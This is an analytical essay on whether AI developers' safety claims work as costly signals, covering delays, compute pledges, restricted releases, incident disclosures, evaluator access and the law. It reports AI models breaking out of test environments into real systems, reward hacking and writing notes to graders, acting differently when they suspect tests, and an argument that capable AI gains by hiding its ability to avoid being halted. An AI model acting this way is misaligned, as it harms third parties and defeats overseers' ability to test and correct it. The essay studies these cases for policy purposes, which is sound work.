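A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the lab runs one test and reports that it flagged the model, the rival should raise its estimate to 40%. Now suppose the lab runs ten independent tests of this kind and reports only the worst result. At least one test will flag a harmless model about 65% of the time, so the same report should raise the rival's estimate only to about 15%. If the rival suspects, but isn't sure, that the lab chose the worst of several results, its estimate will fall between those figures. A lab that ran only one test will then find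 its warning given less weight than it deserves.

The model implies that a warning is most credible only when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. This puts everyone else at a disadvantage, because the companies most able to check a warning are those with similar AI models, while the public and most legislators have neither the models nor the expertise.

Rivals can also hold one another to promises of restraint. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms develop AI at a safe speed because each expects the other to start racing if it catches them cheating. Slow detection weakens this threat. If full speed is 1, the safe speed is *g* and detection takes a time *L*, a firm that cheats gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With a safe speed of 0.6 and six months to detection, the lead equals 2.4 months of work at full speed. A promise to go slowly is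 therefore more believable if others would quickly notice a breach.

### Signals that companies choose

A population of frogs needs many generations to change its colour, but a company can rewrite a disclosure in an afternoon once it learns which phrases readers trust. Rosenstock connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that measures tend to stop working when people aim for them, and to the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. If regulators start to reward long risk reports, companies will write them whether or not they do more safety work.

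Vague language makes the problem worse. Rosenstock notes that sellers can shift the meaning of "unit" or "bushel" more easily than that of "kilogram", and that buyers may tolerate a series of small deceptions because the word remains somewhat useful. The meaning of "low" risk is similarly easy to shift. Companies can also pass their messages through academic or government channels, whether deliberately or not, so that readers mistake a commercial statement for a disinterested one.

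Still, Rosenstock warns against analysing companies purely as strategists. Disclosure habits can spread because the companies that have them prosper, even if nobody planned this. A misleading signal also isn't proof of bad intentions. Evolutionary models may therefore describe companies better than the contrast with frogs suggests.

Deliberate choice also has a clear benefit, because a company, unlike a frog, can agree in advance to let someone check its claims. Brundage points out that nuclear powers accepted carefully designed inspections of weapons sites by their adversaries.

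### When the developer does not know

A frog doesn't know how toxic it is, but this doesn't make its colour less reliable, because predators kill brightly coloured frogs that aren't toxic. A developer, however, decides what to claim, so its safety claims can be no more reliable than its knowledge of how safe its systems are.

Rosenstock emphasises that developers know much more than anyone else, which gives them room to mislead. But even developers may not know enough about their own systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it, such an AI does better by appearing less capable, whatever its aims. Capability tests would then fail in the cases where people most need them. The argument assumes that the AI can control how capable it appears and benefits from avoiding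 a halt. If the argument is right, a developer could honestly publish every test result and still be wrong about how capable its AI is.

Penalties deter such a developer less than one that knows it is unsafe. In the earlier example with a penalty of 400, being believed is worth 100, and the signal costs a safe developer 13 on average and an unsafe one 125. A developer that knows it is unsafe stays silent. An unsafe developer that believes it is 90% likely to be safe expects the signal to cost about 24, so it makes the claim. A penalty of about 2,000 would stop it, but would also stop a safe developer with the same doubts. Penalties separate developers by how safe they believe they are. They can make those beliefs more accurate only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to investigate before making a claim.

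### What must hold for the comparison to work

1. The signal must make a specific claim that an outsider could find to be false.
2. Receivers must treat developers that send the signal differently from those that don't, and must be willing to act on bad news despite commercial or military pressure.
3. A developer without the quality must lose more, or gain less, by sending the signal. For safety claims, that means unsafe developers. For public warnings, it means developers of harmless models, which at present seem to lose very little by exaggerating.
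4. Someone must test claims often enough to catch fakers before a catastrophe does, and must be able to see evidence that the developer did not select.
5. The results must reach other receivers and affect how they treat that developer the next time.
6. Developers must know roughly how safe their own models are, or have a strong reason to find out.
7. The signal must remain informative after developers learn that readers rely on it.

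## Costs a developer pays up front: money, computing power, delay and unfavourable disclosure

An up-front cost can separate safe developers from unsafe ones only if the unsafe ones would lose more from it, and it isn't obvious why they would. A careless company loses about as much from a week without training as a careful one does. Developers still point to what they have spent or given up when they ask people to trust them, and some policy researchers think such costs can make promises about AI more believable.

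### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations and applied them to AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest used the same four kinds to ask how the United States could reassure rival countries about its AI. The table combines Patell and Guest's account of how each kind works with examples from CSET.

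| Kind | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the price? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Checking AI systems year after year |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, the sender can win some of it back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

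Tying hands creates a penalty cost. Sunk and installment costs count as up-front costs here, even though installments fall due later, because the developer pays them whether or not its claims are true.

Patell and Guest doubt that sunk or installment costs would reassure a country that feared an American attack. An aggressive United States would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone while it built powerful AI, so it would incur the same costs and attack later. A similar problem could arise with companies. A careless developer that everyone trusts keeps the money that a careful one spends on precautions, so it may have at least as much reason to spend money on gaining trust.

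They find reducible costs more promising, because how much the sender gets back can depend on how it behaves. For example, a government could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. CSET's example of interpretable models lacks this feature, because a model that engineers can understand is useful to its owner whether or not the owner keeps its promises.

It helps to ask whether outsiders can observe each cost and whether it would be higher for a less safe developer. It also matters whether the money buys only safety or also improves the product, since even a developer with no interest in safety will pay for a better product.

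### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* compares two signals from AI companies. The first was the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers liked the card, but according to the paper, the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it by leading competitors to hurry their own safety reviews. The second was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper credits Anthropic with a "willingness to avoid exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. It classes the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up future revenue that it could not win back.

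Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. According to Futurism's summary of New York Times reporting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her and said the paper put the company at risk during a federal investigation. The Decoder relays a New Yorker account that Altman then tried to get Toner removed and misrepresented some board members' views to others. Altman reportedly called his approach ham-fisted but not manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days with support from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff, and Toner lost her seat.

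The episode also tested another of OpenAI's signals, the board's power to fire Altman. He had often told governments that they could take comfort from this power, and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, described it to Axios (2023) as a costly signal whose relevance was still uncertain. The board did fire Altman but could not keep him out, so the arrangement put him at less risk than it had appeared to.

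Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying Claude, though it is hard to say how large. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had an early version in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He thinks the world "gained a few months" and that Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI. Outsiders could not see the delay at the time, because a company holding back a finished product looks the same as one that hasn't finished it.

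The revenue Anthropic lost by delaying Claude depended on how well Claude would have sold, which has little to do with how safe it was, so the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than of Claude's safety. Suppose a delay costs any company 50 and earns it trust worth 30. A company that also values slowing the AI race at 40 comes out 20 ahead, while one that doesn't care about the race loses 20, so only the first delays. If the trust is worth 60, both delay, and the delay no longer shows which company cares about the race. Few customers or regulators were judging AI companies on safety in 2022, so Anthropic's delay was probably stronger evidence of sincerity than the same decision would be today.

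### Computing power and safety staff

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which comes mainly from expensive specialised chips, and the amount available limits how many experiments researchers can run.

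Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said that it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, so work by other teams might count towards it. Tech Brew reports that in 2026 the New Yorker put the Superalignment team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

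The wording would have made even an honest effort hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. The words "to date" also fixed the amount at its 2023 level. Suppose OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year and the team received 5% of the 2023 amount annually. That would be 5% of the company's total in the first year but only about 0.6% in the fourth, and OpenAI could say it had kept its promise.

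Patell and Guest describe two problems with promises between countries, and both apply here. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a much richer sender later. The sender's intentions can also change when different people take charge. Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, had voted to dismiss Altman and did not return to work after Altman came back. Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to get it more chips.

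OpenAI's pledge did the opposite of what the separating condition requires. To keep it, OpenAI would have had to give up a fifth of its 2023 supply of computing power, which was scarce. Breaking it did the company almost no harm until former insiders talked to reporters.

Safety staff may be a better signal than computing power, because they can see what outsiders can't. If researchers who worry about AI will work for a careless company only at higher pay, or not at all, that company has to spend more to build the same team. Outsiders may also notice when such people leave. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) names eight more people who left OpenAI after that, including cofounder John Schulman.

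However, people change jobs for many reasons, and companies can discourage them from explaining why. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. When such a clause exists, a former employee's silence is poor evidence that nothing was wrong at the company.

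The size of a safety team is also a poor guide to what it can do. Superalignment had about 25 people and published research, but one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Much of what safety researchers do also improves the product. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell, so a company would employ some safety researchers even if it had no interest in preventing catastrophes.

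### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others would get access first, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to test their products against it. Anthropic warned that general release might help people carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web puts the number of partners at roughly 50. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model not on general sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

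This restriction was easier to observe than the 2022 delay because Anthropic announced it and people outside the programme couldn't get the model. Its cost was harder to judge. Anthropic still earned some revenue because partners paid for access, at five times the price of its Opus 4.7 model according to Claude Fast's user guide, *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic also kept models of this class from the public for only about two months before releasing one, Fable 5. An executive told Fortune (2026) that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

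Outside experts disagreed about why Anthropic restricted Mythos. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, pointing to the thousands of serious vulnerabilities that Mythos had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), a technology insider called the warnings hype that helped Anthropic corner the market. Both could be right, since a real danger can also be good publicity. On 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to The Next Web.

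Economists offer a third explanation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can either sell to everyone at once or try its product on a few users first. The chance that a trial reveals how harmful the product is equals

(μ/κ)^α

Here μ is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number needed for certainty, and α, which is less than 1, sets how quickly small trials become informative. A trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of producing the information if α is 0.5, and an 87% chance if α is 0.1. A developer that is very unsure about its product, and can still withdraw it, may therefore restrict a release for its own benefit. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example. They also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and don't bear all the harm they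 cause, so developers left to themselves would not test as society would want.

In this model, a developer with serious doubts has more to learn from a trial than a confident one. A restricted release is therefore better evidence that the developer thinks its AI system might be dangerous than that the system is safe, which fits the alarm reading of the comparison with frogs. Restricting release is also more credible than a verbal warning, because a company with a harmless system that would sell well loses nothing by calling it dangerous but loses sales by withholding it. The restriction is less credible if the publicity is worth more than the lost sales.

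The restriction directly improved safety to some extent by giving software makers time to repair their products before a model of this kind reached everyone else. Anthropic presumably also benefited from its partners' reports and from closer relations with some very large customers.

### Slower training after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then slowed its reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in RL on the latest models it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this was narrower than the word "pause"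 implies. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. The company also expanded its monitoring, which increased the computing power needed for the monitored activities by roughly 20%, and said that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Two weeks later, after reporting that its models had also broken into outside systems, Anthropic gave its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company says that for several weeks it paused higher-risk RL environments (the sets of tasks and graders that models train on). Some were still paused at the end of August.

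Anthropic took other measures before the incidents. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to please its graders without doing the tasks properly. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features.

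Outsiders could not observe most of this directly, so they have to rely on the companies' descriptions. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks developers' safety claims are generally too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers need far more concrete published evidence before audits can mean much. For example, OpenAI's 20% figure is a share of the monitored activity only, so nobody outside can convert it into a share of the company's budget. Anthropic's terms "several weeks" and "higher-risk" are even less precise.

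One up-front cost of slower training, repairing faulty training environments, could separate safe developers from unsafe ones. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 environments, and repairing a faulty one takes an engineer five days. If 10% of the first company's environments are faulty and 40% of the second's, the first needs 500 days of work to repair them all and the second needs 2,000. Meeting the same standard therefore costs the less careful company four times as much, just as a degree costs a less able student more in Spence's model.

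But a reader who looked only at spending would misjudge the two companies, because the second could truthfully announce that it had spent 2,000 days on repairs and seem four times as committed as the first. OpenAI's great cost and Anthropic's month-long freeze are ambiguous in the same way, since they could show how seriously the companies took safety or how much had gone wrong. Proof that a developer had met a demanding standard would help, and that requires someone able to check its environments.

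The spending apparently improved safety. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. This comparison, which comes from Anthropic, shows that bad environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but it does not measure how much of that behaviour the repairs prevented.

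Repairs also improve the product. Customers who pay for working software don't want a model that has learned to fool the tests, so developers would fix some of these faults for commercial reasons, though perhaps more slowly. Pausing a large training run has less obvious commercial value, so it may be better evidence that a company puts safety first. But a company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to slow down.

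### Why spending is a weak measure of safety work

Even an exact safety budget would not show how much work the money paid for. If the Superalignment team received the oldest hardware, a count of its chips would have overstated what it could do. Anthropic paid for both automated monitors and human reviewers, but it found that the reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct warnings, which left flawed environments in use. OpenAI's monitoring could use a lot of computing power and still miss the behaviour that matters.

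Developers also decide what counts as spending on safety. Better server security may prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but it also protects trade secrets and customers' data. If regulators rewarded large safety budgets, companies could count existing security or reliability work as safety spending.

The people or systems doing the safety work may also do it poorly. Suppose a company relies on an AI model for much of its research, and the model does worse work on safety than on other subjects without disclosing it. The company could then spend as much on safety as on making its models more capable and get much less for its money. Its managers might not know this, so their published budget could mislead readers even if every figure was accurate.

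### Publishing unfavourable findings

A developer can publish bad news about its own models for little money, but doing so can harm its reputation and draw regulators' attention. A developer with more to hide has more to lose by publishing everything it finds, so such disclosure is a better candidate for an honest signal than a large budget.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by hacking into fictional companies. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but Anthropic and a partner firm had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed.

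In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

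Two facts make this disclosure more convincing than an ordinary safety claim. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so the company could perhaps have kept quiet. The affected organisations, the software registry and the partner firm also had their own records, so they could have contradicted many of the details if Anthropic had misreported them.

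Anthropic's disclosure followed one by OpenAI, however, which had announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, by which time people were likely to ask whether other companies had similar problems. Disclosing second also let Anthropic point out differences in its favour, including that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw.

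The number of incidents a developer reports is hard to interpret without knowing how well it searched. A developer would report three incidents if it had four and found three-quarters of them, or if it had twelve and found a quarter. Anthropic reported in September that its first search had missed an incident from January, the fourth it had found. The company discovered it in August, in transcripts that the search had overlooked, while gathering records for METR. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Sharing records with an outside evaluator improved the disclosure before the evaluator had published anything.

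Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents more than the facts it reported. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By the end of August it described them as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. Models had used motivated reasoning to explain away signs that the internet was real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation. Anthropic had warned in July that it might update its account, and publishing a less flattering one counts in its favour. But the dates and numbers in the July post deserved more trust than its judgement about the cause, because they were much easier to check.

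Where a company publishes bad news also matters. Fortune reports that a controversial guardrail in Fable 5 appeared deep in a 319-page safety document. Researchers found it within days and complained, and Anthropic promised to be more transparent. A company that puts an awkward fact deep in a long document may hope to get credit for candour while few people notice the fact. The July incidents, by contrast, had their own page.

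Unfavourable disclosure has a clearer direct benefit for safety than the other costs considered here. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic then urged other developers to examine their own records. Disclosure does little to improve the developer's product, so commercial self-interest is a less likely motive for it than for repairs to training.

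### The European Commission and the price of candour

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. In October 2026 it emerged that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the rules' first test. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents.

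In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and fines could reach 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

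Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Suppose disclosing an incident does a company 10 units of harm through bad publicity, and being caught hiding one does 100. Silence then does less expected harm only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. If disclosure also brings an investigation and its harm rises to 30, that threshold rises to 30%. Neither organisation that Anthropic reached in July had noticed a break-in, so some companies may well put their chances of being caught below 30%.

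This would be bad for readers of safety disclosures. A developer with no incidents has nothing to report, and readers can't tell it apart from one that hides its incidents. The extra burden falls on developers that had incidents, looked for them and reported them truthfully.

It is too early to say that the Commission has made disclosing a break-in worse for companies than staying silent. It had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, and its reported concern is with the break-ins and the companies' safeguards, not with the decision to disclose them. A regulator could hardly ignore a break-in just because the company responsible had admitted it. The request for more documents may also mean that the companies did not disclose everything.

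In the example, if being caught hiding an incident cost a company 300 instead of 100, silence would again be cheaper than disclosure only when the chance of being caught was below 10%, even with the investigation. The Commission could therefore investigate companies that disclose incidents without discouraging disclosure, provided it treated concealment much more harshly and had some way of discovering it.

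## Costs a developer pays if its claim is false: inspection, fines, lawsuits and lost trust

Fines for false claims, lawsuits from misled customers and the loss of a regulator's trust fall mainly on dishonest companies, unlike the cost of a pause in training. Penalties are therefore a closer parallel than spending to how a bird treats a bright insect, tasting it and dropping it only if it is bitter. Almost any developer can afford to publish a safety claim, but one whose claim is false has more to fear from a check.

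What a false claim can be expected to cost depends on three things:

chance of inspection × chance that the inspection finds the fault × loss that follows

In the earlier example, inspectors caught 30% of false claims, and a company they caught lost 400. They might have reached 30% by inspecting half of all claims and finding the fault in 60% of the false ones they inspected. The expected penalty for a false claim is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 400 = 120. If the inspection rate, the detection rate or the loss is zero, the expected penalty is also zero, so raising fines has no effect if nobody inspects.

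The three also affect honest companies differently. Suppose again that publishing a claim costs 5 and that inspectors wrongly judge 2% of true claims to be false when they inspect half of them.

| Change | Expected cost to the honest | Expected cost to the dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 125 |
| Inspect every claim | 21 | 245 |
| Double the loss to 800 | 21 | 245 |
| Find the fault in 80% of inspected false claims | 13 | 165 |

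Inspecting every claim has the same effect as doubling the loss, and a larger fine is much cheaper for a government than more inspectors. But both measures make honest companies lose more to inspectors' mistakes. Inspectors who miss fewer faults without raising more false alarms increase losses only for dishonest companies.

### Evaluators with company laptops

On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

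Dmytro Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, summarises the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

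This is a large change from the terms for Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw only Anthropic's own report and needed the company's permission to publish. An evaluator who can check a claim against the records behind it is more likely to notice if it is wrong. The right to describe redactions also helps readers allow for what is missing.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The arrangement is somewhat weaker than that, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't send its examiners away. A company that expected an inspection to go badly could decline to invite anyone.

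METR's past work shows how much outside testing depends on developers' consent. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, and METR worked in partnership with developers on 12 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without the developers' help because anyone can download the weights. If only a company's own staff use a closed model, outsiders cannot test it without the company's help.

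METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it free use of their models and the access it needs to inspect them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. An evaluator that depends on companies for access can still be honest, but it has a reason to be lenient that a predator doesn't have.

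### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work at Anthropic has already tested a claim from the company's August 2026 risk report, which said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The claim matters because AI that speeds up AI research could leave less time to notice and fix dangers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

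METR had read a less definite private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

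In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold by that date. In METR's view, then, the public report had understated how much the research had accelerated.

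Anthropic thought its public sentence was more likely true than false, so it was not a lie. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 as easily as 1.97, and would not guess that the company thought the figure might already be above 2. A penalty for misleading statements might have covered this sentence, but a penalty only for false ones probably would not have.

METR's estimate of the speed-up, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), doesn't settle whether the August claim was true. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The estimate is for October, not July, and it compares Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, whereas the August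 claim compared research with AI to research without it. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

Outsiders can't check much of this. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could and couldn't discuss, but as Brinsa reports, it also said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR's access began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower redaction categories, which may explain why the broader right applied. According to the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company would be unable to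 silence its evaluators, which is true of their conclusions but less so of their evidence.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing how to speed up AI research could make the danger worse, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get the assessment at all, but wants Congress to demand the full version. With a subpoena, Congress would not need Anthropic's consent.

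Another weakness is that corrections are slow. The August report described the situation on 15 July, and METR published its criticism 113 days later, whereas a bird finds out within seconds whether an insect is bitter. If a company's models are improving twice as fast as before, they improve as much in 113 days as they used to in more than seven months, so the model in question may already be out of date when a correction arrives.

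An earlier review had more effect on the text of the developer's report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a small staff survey with coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed with the conclusion because later tests of the model supported it, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's changes.

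In both cases the inspector accepted the overall rating but objected to how Anthropic had supported or worded it. This is mildly reassuring about the rating, but it also shows that a document can contain faults ordinary readers would miss, even when its author knows an outsider will read it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

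### When the model knows it is being tested

Testing a model directly can mislead an inspector, because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. A bird doesn't have this problem, since an insect can't turn bitter when it notices the bird tasting it. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 often seemed to act on such a suspicion, though not necessarily by behaving better.

Suppose that an unsafe model detects the test in 40% of inspections and then behaves safely. Inspectors' chance of finding the fault falls from 60% to 36%. If they inspect half of all claims, they catch only 18% of the false ones. The expected cost of a false claim falls from 125 to 77, below the 100 a company gains by being believed, so dishonest companies start making the claim again. This can happen even if the companies didn't train their models to behave differently during tests and don't know that they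 do.

Inspecting records of real work partly avoids this problem, because a model doing its ordinary work has fewer signs that it is being inspected. METR's assessment of research speed relied on internal measurements and interviews, and Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. But the developer keeps those records, and for this assessment Anthropic could decline individual requests. An inspector would also miss any behaviour that the developer's monitoring failed to record.

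### What the law says about false statements

METR can embarrass a company but can't fine it. A false safety claim could cost a developer money under four sets of rules, which cover different statements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Large developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million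 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file the required reports or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act is stricter, but it is directed at what companies tell regulators. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model if it intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, refuses to let the Commission evaluate the model, or breaks the Act's other rules on such models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false sentence in a blog post does not by itself bring a fine under these provisions, but repeating it in reply to a formal request could.

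Under US securities law, Rule 10b-5 prohibits anyone from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling shares, or leaving out a material fact needed to keep other statements from misleading. Investors who sue a company under this rule have to show that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement, and that it lost them money. A separate rule lets buyers recover losses from the company without proving intent if there is a material falsehood in the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public.

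| Rules | Statements covered | Who can act | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public or private statements about catastrophic risk; a large developer's statements about following its framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A large developer's false statements under the Act | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Replies to the Commission's formal requests | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
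| US securities law | Statements that matter to investors | Federal authorities and investors | No fixed total; depends largely on investors' losses |

The California exception for good faith lowers the risk to honest developers, which helps meet the separating condition. It could also protect a developer that avoided finding out how safe its models were, but only if the developer persuaded a court that its statement was reasonable. Under the EU rules, a company can be penalised for a false answer given carelessly, so it has a stronger reason to check before answering.

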